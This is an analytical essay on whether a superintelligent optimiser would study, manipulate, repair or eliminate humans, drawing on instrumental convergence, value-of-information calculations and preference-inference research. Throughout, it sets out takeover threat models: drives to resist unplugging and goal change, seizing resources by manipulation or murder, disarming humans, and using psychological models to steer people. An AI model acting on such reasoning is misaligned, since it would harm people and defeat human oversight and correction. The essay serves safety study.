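# Whether a superintelligent optimiser would study human irrationality and fragility or remove them as obstacles

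## What is being asked, and what does instrumental convergence claim?

An optimiser is an agent that chooses the actions it expects to score highest by its own goal. A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Since the 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about what a superintelligent optimiser would do, particularly to people. Part of that argument concerns the fact that people reason badly in predictable ways and have bodies that fail easily. A superintelligent optimiser might study these limits, or it might treat them as obstacles and remove them.

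"Remove them" can mean two things. The agent could remove human irrationality and fragility, leaving people alive with better judgement and sturdier bodies, or it could eliminate those limits by removing the people. An argument that concludes only that the agent would "remove them" is unfinished, because that conclusion is compatible with both outcomes.

### The two human limits

Irrationality here means that people's judgements and choices systematically depart from what would best serve their own aims. The framing effect is among the best-established examples. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600, and to choose between two programmes against it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. Tversky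 and Kahneman gave a second group the same choice, described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Most of that group chose the second. The outcomes are the same in both descriptions, so someone who cares about lives has no reason to choose differently because of the wording.

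The word "regular" matters in the definition because random mistakes are hard to exploit, whereas anyone who knows about framing can predict which way a crowd will lean and choose the wording to suit. The definition also measures people only against their own aims. A smoker is irrational in this sense if he wants to stop but puts it off every day, but not if he would rather have the cigarettes than the extra years of life.

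Human fragility means that people can live only in narrow physical conditions and are vulnerable to injury, disease and ageing. When the heart stops, a person loses consciousness within seconds and starts to suffer lasting brain damage within minutes. Core body temperature has to stay within a few degrees of 37 °C. An artificial agent would have physical needs too (electricity, cooling, hardware), but unlike a human, it could keep copies of itself in several places.

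### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. A plane ticket is an instrumental goal for someone who buys it to get somewhere. An optimiser wants a thing, in this sense, if it ranks outcomes with that thing above outcomes without it, whether or not it has feelings.

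The stock example in this literature is an optimiser whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose one plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain, and another has a 50% chance of yielding 3,000 and otherwise yields none. The optimiser takes the second plan, because its expected yield is 0.5 × 3,000 = 1,500 paperclips. It makes the same choice whatever either plan does to the neighbours, because only paperclips count towards its score.

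The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) puts forward the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of more or less any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. This is the standard reply to the objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that paperclips are a stupid thing to want. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. He draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every moral truth without changing what it wants. Bostrom argues that the thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong, for instance because another standing desire might override any motivation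 that came from moral beliefs.

Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pains that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner. Parfit was calling an aim irrational, whereas the framing effect is irrational in the sense that it is a failure to serve whatever aims one has.

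Bostrom lists several limits to the thesis. A very simple mind might not have room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns which agents are possible, not how likely each kind is or how hard it would be to build one with a goal the designer chose.

Some critics still think the thesis is misleading. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to treating an intelligent agent as an optimiser with one overriding goal that determines all its others. AI systems learn from texts that express many different human values, and the paper argues that having a plurality of values helps an intelligence stay adaptable in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to shed it. This does not rule out a paperclip maximiser. But if the paper is right about the systems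 people will actually build, the pure optimiser is an idealisation, and conclusions about it apply only partly to real machines.

### What the convergence claim is

If final goals can vary this freely, predicting what a superintelligence would do seems very hard. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some prediction is still possible, because agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals.

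The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the idea its first full statement. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described a set of "drives", by which he meant tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example was a robot that wants only to play good chess, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his presentation of the paper, went through what follows from that one want:

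- It would try to improve itself, because a faster or better algorithm pays off in every later game.
- It would make its goals explicit and try to act rationally, because an agent with muddled preferences wastes its resources.
- It would guard its goals against change, because a robot that came to prefer checkers would play less chess.
- It would resist being unplugged, because an unplugged robot plays no chess at all.
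- It would gather space, time, energy and matter, because almost any goal goes better with more of them.

Omohundro (2013) returned to the subject in *Rational agents have universal drives* and sorted the drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Efficiency belongs with the others because an efficiency improvement uses resources once and then saves them for as long as the system runs.

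Bostrom's own list has five entries, which overlap with Omohundro's:

1. Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal next year, even if it puts no value on its own existence.
2. Goal preservation: a future self with the same goal will keep pursuing it, so the present agent has reason to stop anyone from altering it.
3. Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions, whatever the decisions are about.
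4. Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
5. Resource acquisition: with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any project, and gathering them from space becomes cheap once probes can copy themselves.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. People file tax returns without any drive to do so. The same applies to greed and aggression. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It*, compares the case to a chess program that beats its opponent without feeling competitive.

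Two of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists have different implications for how an optimiser would treat human limits. Cognitive enhancement favours studying them, because people act on the same world as the optimiser, and an accurate model of them, including their errors, should improve its forecasts. Resource acquisition favours removal. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an agent and "certainly constitute physical resources". Self-preservation and goal preservation also favour removal wherever people can switch the agent off or rewrite it. The case for study is conditional, since Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to seek knowledge it cannot use, and learning about people has drawbacks as well as benefits.

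A strategy must also be more than useful to count as convergent. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a strategy X as convergent if, for the great majority of possible goals (the entry picks 90% as an arbitrary threshold), the best plan the agent can find uses X. A $20,000 plane ticket would help a traveller reach San Francisco, but if someone else sells the same seat for $400, few travellers' best plans would include buying the expensive one. Similarly, a theory of human error would be of some use to a paperclip maximiser, and human bodies contain useful atoms, but neither fact makes studying or killing people convergent, because for most goals the best plan that included the strategy would have to beat every plan that didn't. Broad strategies such as "acquire resources" pass this test far more easily than narrow ones such as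 "acquire resources with pickaxes", and anything an optimiser might do about human irrationality or fragility in particular is fairly narrow.

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish a weak and a strong version of Omohundro's thesis. They find the weak version, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, almost certainly true. The strong version, that it very likely would, needs further assumptions, and they offer humans as possible counterexamples, since many never try to become more rational and some avoid it on principle. A reader replied beneath the post that someone who gives up a little rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as the thesis would predict. That hardly explains people who avoid learning itself. Later writers have built formal models to settle how strong a version holds, and they disagree. Tarsney (2025),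 in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but perhaps limited predictive use, while *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no leading defence establishes a version strong enough to support the usual warnings about AI.

### Four things an optimiser could do about human limits

The possible outcomes range from study to removal, with steering and repair between them. Study means building a model of people that predicts what they do or explains why. Steering means using knowledge of human errors to influence what people do. Repair means changing a person to remove a human limit, as medicine does. Removal means killing people or taking away their power to affect what happens.

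That last definition is deliberately broad because an optimiser could leave everyone alive and still take control of every decision that matters. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that a superintelligence would want, among other things, to end people's ability to bother it, for instance by making sure they can't detonate nuclear weapons near its infrastructure. It could achieve that by either disarming people or killing them.

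The four outcomes are not mutually exclusive, and people have done all four to horses. Drivers learned that horses startle at things they glimpse behind them, and fitted blinkers to keep them pulling. Vets treated lameness and colic. After tractors arrived, farmers sent large numbers of healthy horses to slaughter. None of this required anyone to hate horses, and owners provided much of the veterinary care to keep them working.

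Study tends to come first because the others draw on it. Omohundro's talk gives an example of how study turns into steering. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for every leg of the journey and go round for ever. An adversary who notices this can keep selling him tickets, and Omohundro thinks adversaries have a standing incentive to look for such inconsistencies. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh reply that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but rarely let anyone drain them repeatedly with the same trick. Their reply is based on how people exploit each other, so it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

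Steering people and removing them can also be competing ways to reach the same goal. Omohundro wrote in 2013 that if others hold resources, a rational system will have reason to take those resources by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". An agent with no preference among these methods would choose by effort and risk, which depend partly on human limits. Predictable errors make people easier to manipulate, and frail bodies make them easier to murder.

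### Three kinds of agent

How an optimiser would treat people therefore depends a great deal on its final goal, and the orthogonality thesis allows for very different goals. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have scientific curiosity or benevolent concern for others. It could have both, one or neither, and these cases need to be considered separately.

An indifferent agent, such as the paperclip maximiser, has a final goal that does not depend on what happens to people. Study, steering, repair and removal are all tools to such an agent. It might well repair people for as long as their work was worth more than the resources needed to repair them, as the horse owners did with their horses.

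A knowledge-valuing agent has learning or explaining as its final goal. An indifferent agent would also learn a great deal, but Arbital's entry distinguishes the two by motive. Natural selection gave humans curiosity as a separate drive, so they enjoy finding things out whether or not it benefits them, whereas a paperclip maximiser would value a fact only for the extra paperclips it could bring. The object of an agent's curiosity also matters, since Bostrom's imaginary machine that wants only the decimals of pi seeks knowledge of a sort, but nothing in its goal would make it study humans.

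A caring agent has a final goal that includes the good of people. Bostrom thinks deliberate effort might produce one, though an agent whose goal is to calculate pi would probably be easier to build. Instrumental convergence also applies to caring agents. They would gather resources because more energy and matter would let them support more people in longer and happier lives. They would not take those resources from the people they care about, just as someone who treasures an oak does not cut it down for timber. It is harder to say whether they would leave human irrationality and fragility unchanged, because that depends on whether a person's good includes staying the way they are.

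## When is knowledge about people worth its cost to an optimiser?

Studying people takes time and computing power that an optimiser could use to pursue its goal directly. Decision theory has a standard way to work out whether the knowledge would be worth those resources, called the value of information. This is the expected payoff of the best decisions the agent could make with the information, minus the expected payoff of the best decision it could make without it.

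Suppose an indifferent agent has two plans. Plan A relies on people's help, and yields 100 if they cooperate and 0 if they resist. The agent thinks these are equally likely. Plan B avoids people and yields 60. Without further knowledge, plan A is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average, so the agent chooses plan B and gets 60. If it could first find out what people would do, it would choose plan A when they were going to cooperate and plan B when they weren't, which is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 on average. The knowledge is therefore worth 80 − 60 = 20, and the agent gains from any study that reveals what people would do and costs less than 20.

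Real studies are less reliable than that. If a forecast is right 80% of the time, plan A is worth 80 after a prediction of cooperation, and the agent expects 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 overall, so the forecast is worth 10. If it is right only 60% of the time, plan A is worth 60 after the same prediction, which is no better than plan B. The agent might as well take plan B whatever the prediction, so the forecast is worth nothing, even though it contains some information about people.

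The same holds for any information that could change no decision. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010), a game theory paper, applies this test to two players who each know something about the other's situation. One player's knowledge is worthless to the other if it leaves the other's best action unchanged. Neither player will accept a loss now unless he expects information in return that makes up for it. So an optimiser would treat people well for the sake of what they know only if they knew something that could change its plans.

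*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of the test that needs no numbers. It represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A fact passes the test if knowing it would help the agent predict the payoff it is trying to influence, beyond what it can predict from what it already observes. In one example, a university wants to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's school affects their education, but gender has no effect on grades in this imaginary group, so an accurate predictor has a reason to use the school but not gender. A fact that fails the test is worthless to the agent whatever the payoffs are. Every fact about people would fail only if nothing people did could affect how the agent's choices turned out. That is unlikely for an agent that shares a planet with them, so the value of knowing about people is more likely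 to become small than to disappear.

### Good's theorem

The forecasts above were worth 20, 10 and 0, and none had negative value. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian agent, which revises its beliefs by the rules of probability and then takes the act with the highest expected utility. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should use everything he knows about the race, and not just the fact that the champion jockey is riding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the problem to earlier writers. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931.

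The two plans illustrate the proof. Each plan's expected payoff can be split into two parts, one from the cases where people cooperate and one from the cases where they don't. Plan A's 50 comes entirely from the cases where they cooperate, so its parts are 50 and 0. Plan B has the same payoff either way, so its parts are 30 and 30. An agent that acts at once has to choose one plan and accept both its parts, which gives 50 + 0 = 50 or 30 + 30 = 60. An agent that learns first can take the larger part in each case, which gives 50 + 30 = 80. Choosing case by case can't do worse, because the agent can still choose the same plan every time.

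Good's proof extends this to any number of acts and findings. Write g(k, j) for the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases where the finding is k. Then:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of acting immediately. They are equal only if the same act is best whatever the optimiser learns.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, brings out several conditions behind the result, apart from the requirement that learning be free:

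- Finding out must not change the facts that matter. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it.
- The agent must expect to reason well afterwards. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes his captor is about to implant a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He has no reason to run the experiment.
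- The decision theory has to be of the right type. Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of them would be.

Newcomb's problem illustrates the last condition. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the player to take that box alone and leave a second box, which visibly holds $1,000. An evidential reasoner would decline a free look inside the closed box, because he knows that after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

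The theorem also assumes exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide.

The condition that finding out must not change the facts is the hardest to meet when an optimiser studies people, because people notice when someone is studying them. Suppose plan B yields only 40, so that without a study the optimiser would take plan A and expect 50. If a study used no resources but alarmed people so that only one in ten would still cooperate, the optimiser would expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, which is 4 less than it would expect without the study.

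Game theorists have long known that information can hurt the player who gets it. In some games, the player who moves second does worse if they see the first player's move. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that, except in special cases, the marginal value of information can be negative in any game unless one restricts in advance how the game may change.

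Knowledge can also hurt an agent whose choices others can predict. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a psychologist who works out which of two boxes a man would choose if he had no evidence either way, and puts $1 in that box. A friend who saw her do it offers him a note naming the box, and he thinks the note is 90% likely to be right. He can expect the full dollar if he refuses to read the note, but if he reads it, he will follow it, and his expected payoff falls to 90 cents.

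Bostrom has a similar reservation about the standard model, which assumes that other agents can't see into the agent making the decision. An early AI system whose developers can inspect and test it is far from meeting that assumption. A superintelligence would come closer if it could hide its inquiries or if it learned from records people had already left. It might also learn a lot just by thinking. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem doesn't require outside observation, provided that the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as a legitimate way of learning.

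### Why interest in people would rise and then fall

Now suppose the agent becomes much more capable, so that plan B yields 98. Without any study, it would choose plan B. A perfect forecast would raise its expected payoff only to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 98 = 99. The forecast's value has therefore fallen from 20 to 1, and a study that would reduce the payoff by 5 is no longer worthwhile.

The full pattern is easier to see with more values for plan B:

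| Plan B pays | Expected payoff without the forecast | Expected payoff with it | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 80 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 | 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The forecast is most valuable when the agent expects to do equally well with or without people. A study that reduces the agent's payoff by 5 is worthwhile only if plan B, working without people, yields between 10 and 90. That range is narrower if the study is unreliable. If plan B yields 98, a forecast must be right more than 98% of the time to be worth anything, because otherwise the agent would ignore it.

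At the other end of the table, an agent that can achieve nothing alone has to rely on people however likely they are to help, so forecasting whether they will cooperate is useless to it. It would still gain a lot from knowing how to persuade them to help. The agent's interest in people should therefore stay high while they can help or hinder it, and fall once they can do neither.

How far it falls depends on the resources needed to study people and the value of their cooperation, both of which the example holds fixed. A more capable agent could study people with fewer resources. If the study took resources worth only 0.1, it would still be worthwhile with plan B at 98. If the value of cooperation grew along with the agent, so that plan A yielded 200, the forecast would be worth 49 even with plan B at 98. The first change is much more plausible, because it is hard to think of help from people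 that would grow in value like this for a system that outperforms them in practically every field. An indifferent superintelligence might therefore go on modelling people for a long time if doing so took almost no resources, while giving up any study that took many.

Bostrom sets similar limits on his claim that agents with many different final goals would tend to seek cognitive enhancement in general. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and if knowledge takes a lot of resources to acquire or store, the agent may prefer to have less. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. An agent might also have a final goal that involves not knowing certain things, or find that ignorance helps it make a credible commitment.

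Bostrom doesn't think an agent has to correct all its own errors. A bookmaker can offer an agent with incoherent probabilities a set of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by leaving its probabilities incoherent.

He does describe one situation in which cognitive enhancement would be extremely valuable. An agent with fairly unbounded goals might be able to become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it prefers. People could probably still help or stop the agent at that point, so a model of people would also be most useful then.

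### What different plans require an agent to know

How much an agent must learn about people depends on what it wants to do with them. To steer people, it needs a model of their minds but needn't know much about their bodies. Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers writing about the risks of building such models into AI systems, point out that manipulation is much easier with a good psychological model. With one, the system can infer what mistakes people might make, what loopholes they might miss and how they would respond to its behaviour.

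To keep people well, an agent also needs a model of their bodies, so that it knows what food, temperature and medical care they need. It also needs a better model of their minds than it would need to steer them. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from what they happen to approve of, given limited information and time. In their example, an AI system that designs a city's transit network and has a detailed model of the people judging the design may learn to produce something that looks good to them, which is often easier than producing something good. An agent trying to look after people has to work out what they actually want, not just what they approve of, and the errors in their judgement make that harder.

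The same knowledge can serve either purpose. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a system recommends posts to a user to get clicks. Its designers want it to match the posts to the user's interests, but it could also show polarising posts that change the user's opinions and make the clicks more predictable. An accurate model of those opinions wouldn't stop the system from changing them, so Everitt and colleagues test separately whether an agent would benefit from knowing something and whether it could benefit from changing it.

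An agent that can ignore people doesn't need a model of their irrationality or their fragility. Arbital discusses a "behaviorist genie", a proposed AI that is extremely good with material objects and technology but can model minds only in a restricted, approved way. It would be less able to manipulate its programmers but could still achieve some very important things. If the design is possible, a highly capable agent could know a lot about matter and very little about minds. The idea is still speculative. Arbital's entry calls the restriction very severe, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano commented there that the idea was too unlikely to become relevant to be worth much thought yet.

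There are also reasons to doubt that an agent would stay ignorant of people by accident. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. They expect an AI trained on human text and video to be far more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world. Today's language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, so they learn much of what they know about people before they could consider whether that knowledge is useful to them. If a superintelligence descended from systems like these, it would already have a basic model of people and would only have to decide whether improving it was worth more resources.

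### Investigation without curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, that every effective agent has to investigate what it doesn't understand, but doesn't have to enjoy investigating or value discovery for its own sake. It can decide what to investigate by calculating the value of the information. They therefore disagree with some people who think that any intelligent mind would be curious, and who expect it to take more interest in humanity than these calculations would justify.

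An agent that calculates whether knowledge is worth pursuing could still allow for discoveries that nobody can foresee, such as treasure buried under an odd patch of dirt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human curiosity already follows rough odds. People rush to investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, take a mild interest in discoloured ground, and feel no curiosity when they wake to find a hand still attached to the wrist. An agent could study which past discoveries had proved unexpectedly useful and set aside some effort for similar cases. It might do this better than people, whose curiosity evolved long before science. Students, for example, often find the mathematics of lightning boring, although it is much more useful than stories about Thor.

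They also see no reason for an agent without curiosity to give itself the emotion. They compare doing so to taking a drug that makes people delight in opening car doors. People open car doors to get in and go somewhere. The drug wouldn't make them any better at that, and it might make them worse if they kept opening and closing the door for pleasure.

In an earlier post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure they value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world. An agent that wants to achieve difficult things probably needs the behaviours, but it wouldn't necessarily value the pleasure.

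Useful investigation would also come to an end. In the textbook version of the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, an agent faces a row of levers that give different rewards and doesn't have time to pull them all. The best strategy is to try some of them, estimate how much the rewards vary, and then keep pulling one good lever until time runs out. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might use up one galaxy over a million years to try every plausible recipe. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, and would never get bored with it.

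An indifferent agent might study people in the same way, intensively at first and then hardly at all. But in the cheesecake example, a recipe's quality stays the same once the agent has learned it. People change their minds, form new alliances and respond to what the agent does, so the agent would have to keep updating its model of them for as long as they mattered to its plans.

The argument is less convincing about how an agent would come to investigate in this detached way. A commenter on Soares's post expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default. A superintelligence could work out for itself that it should explore, but a system in training has to become superintelligent first, and a built-in reward for exploring is a very effective way to get it there. The finished system could then still value exploration for its own sake.

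Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this. They allow that language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their final goals, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about seeking information. But they doubt that these would closely resemble human curiosity, and they suggest that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

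That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with goal preservation, which they rely on elsewhere to argue that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to become a mind that pursued happiness. An agent that already valued discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to keep valuing it. The agent would replace that drive only if it regarded the drive as a tool, or if its other goals outweighed it. Whether the drive survives therefore depends largely on what goals training has given the agent by the time it can modify itself.

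Another commenter on Soares's post argues that training might not produce much curiosity, because curiosity is useful only when the world is novel enough to be worth exploring but regular enough to learn from, and when the learner lives long enough and remembers enough to benefit. Kittens have to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into them, whereas a robot cat could start with a trained network and pool its experience with every other robot cat. Systems that share what they learn and start with a huge stock of human data may need to explore very little for themselves.

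Neither commenter offers an experiment that would settle the question, and the answer may depend on the training method. If inquiry did become a final goal, the calculation with plan A and plan B would no longer determine how much an agent wanted to know, because the agent would value discoveries that could never change its actions.

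## Does predicting human errors require explaining them?

An optimiser that chose to study people would still have to decide how much it needed to understand. If a man smokes every morning and tells his friends he wishes he could stop, anyone who has watched him for a month can predict that he will smoke tomorrow. That prediction is enough for a shopkeeper ordering cigarettes, but it doesn't show whether the man values smoking, or values his health and keeps making a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a reluctant smoker to show that a model can predict someone well and still fail to identify what he values.

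Explaining a smoker's behaviour could mean describing what causes it, such as his dependence on nicotine and the small weight he gives to next year. It could also mean saying which part of the behaviour is an error. A complete account of the causes wouldn't settle that, because behaviour is irrational when it fails to serve the person's own aims, and somebody still has to decide which of the causes count as his aims.

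### Inferring goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores what happens, and a system learns behaviour that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give some reasons to look for the reward function instead of just copying the behaviour. The system may have to outperform the person it learns from, or work in surroundings where the same behaviour would fail but the goal still applies.

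To get from behaviour to goals, the system needs an assumption about how goals produce behaviour. Perfect rationality is too strict, since a single slip would refute it. Most researchers use the noisy-rational model instead, in which a person usually picks the better option but sometimes doesn't, and bad mistakes are rarer than small ones:

P(a) = exp(α × U(a)) / Σ exp(α × U(b))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, U(a) is its value to the person, and the sum runs over every available option b. The number α sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. At α = 0 he chooses at random, and as α grows he comes closer to always choosing it.

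If α is 1 and smoking is worth 2 more to the man than abstaining, he smokes with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. If abstaining is worth 2 more, he smokes with probability 12%. An observer who initially thinks the two cases equally likely, and sees him smoke once, should become 88% confident that he prefers smoking. That rises to 98% after two cigarettes and 99.8% after three. Mistakes are independent in this model, so if the man smokes by mistake every morning, the observer will soon wrongly conclude that he prefers to smoke.

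*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People recognise this as the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things take. Under the noisy-rational model, this student looks the same as one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias is also risky. A system that attributed the missed deadline to a love of short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that he could have more of them.

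### What behaviour cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no method, however powerful the system using it, can recover people's goals without assuming something about how rational they are.

The argument starts by assuming that the observer already knows the smoker's whole policy, meaning what he would do in every possible situation, so watching him longer would teach it nothing. The observer must then split the policy into a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all his reasoning and biases. A pair fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly the known policy.

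Far too many pairs fit. Armstrong and Mindermann build three that are plainly absurd as accounts of a human being:

- **A rational planner with reward R.** R gives the man one point for whatever he in fact does and nothing for anything else, and he always takes the action with the most points. He smokes because he wants to smoke.
- **An anti-rational planner with reward minus R.** He loses a point for whatever he does, and he always takes the action with the lowest score. He hates smoking and unfailingly does what he hates.
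- **A planner with no reward at all.** He wants nothing, and the planner is just a list of what he does.

Most people who knew him would offer another pair: he values his health, and he gives in to temptation. All of these pairs predict that he smokes the same cigarettes on the same mornings. Any reward function can fit his behaviour, because one can always write a planner that ignores the reward and outputs his policy.

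When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Running a fitting pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three absurd pairs consists of the policy plus a line or two of code, such as "score one point for doing what the policy does" and "take the highest score". They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit, and a preference for simplicity does not exclude them.

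The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to record the untidy details of how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are mistakes also vary between cultures, and one person's judgements sometimes change after a short discussion, so choosing one set adds information that the policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture. They admit that simplicity depends on the programming language, since someone could contrive a language in which the sensible pair could be written as a single symbol.

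A further argument doesn't need the conjecture. If the sensible planner and reward function fit the man's behaviour, then so does a pair with both reversed, in which he wants to be ill and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever its reward favours, because the two reversals cancel out. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs in its program, so it is almost as simple, and simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

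Just asking the man does not help either, because what he says about wanting to stop is part of his behaviour, and the absurd pairs fit that too. He may be reporting his real aim or telling his friends what they like to hear. An observer has to assume something about how his words relate to his wants before using his words as evidence.

Observing how a person reasons might reveal more about their goals than observing their actions alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker against a very confident Bob. She calls, either because she wants his money or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls when it is below a half, she wants to flatter him. An observer can infer her goal from this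 process only by knowing which quantity in her head is the estimate of winning, and nothing in a brain is labelled that way. Explaining the process therefore narrows the possibilities, but the observer still has to assume something about what its parts mean.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards to show how bad a wrong guess could be. Whatever the observer decides to do on the person's behalf, there is some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out under which that choice falls short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

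### Supplying the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients "normative assumptions". These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't provide them. People must share some of these assumptions, because they routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree. The theorem doesn't show that the necessary assumptions are numerous or controversial. For example, assuming only that people are fairly good at getting what they want rules out the man who always does what he hates.

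Evans and colleagues had taken this approach two years earlier, by writing particular human errors into the model. One was hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a future reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient the person is. In an example where k is 1 and the delay is in days, smoking a cigarette gives a smoker 10 at once, and refusing it gives him 15 a day later. A week beforehand, he values smoking at 10/8 = 1.25 and refusing at 15/9 = 1.67, so he plans to refuse. When the moment comes, he values smoking at 10 and refusing at 15/2 = 7.5, so he smokes.

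Their test case was a simulated person who could eat at a doughnut shop or a vegetarian café. A naive planner takes the shortest route to the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated planner foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. In one set of three trips, the person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. Under a model without these biases, the trips implied that the person preferred doughnuts. The model that included them gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have had little reason to take the detour.

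Evans and colleagues checked this against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% inferred a preference for the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The result was clearer in a separate experiment, where 120 people who had already seen evidence that the person liked the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of a puzzling route.

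The model is also built on the assumption that the undiscounted values, 15 for refusing the cigarette and 10 for smoking it, are what the man really wants, and that the discounting is his error. The data don't require this assumption, because a man who simply cares more about the present could make the same choices. Most smokers who want to stop would agree with Evans and colleagues, which is a good reason to assume it.

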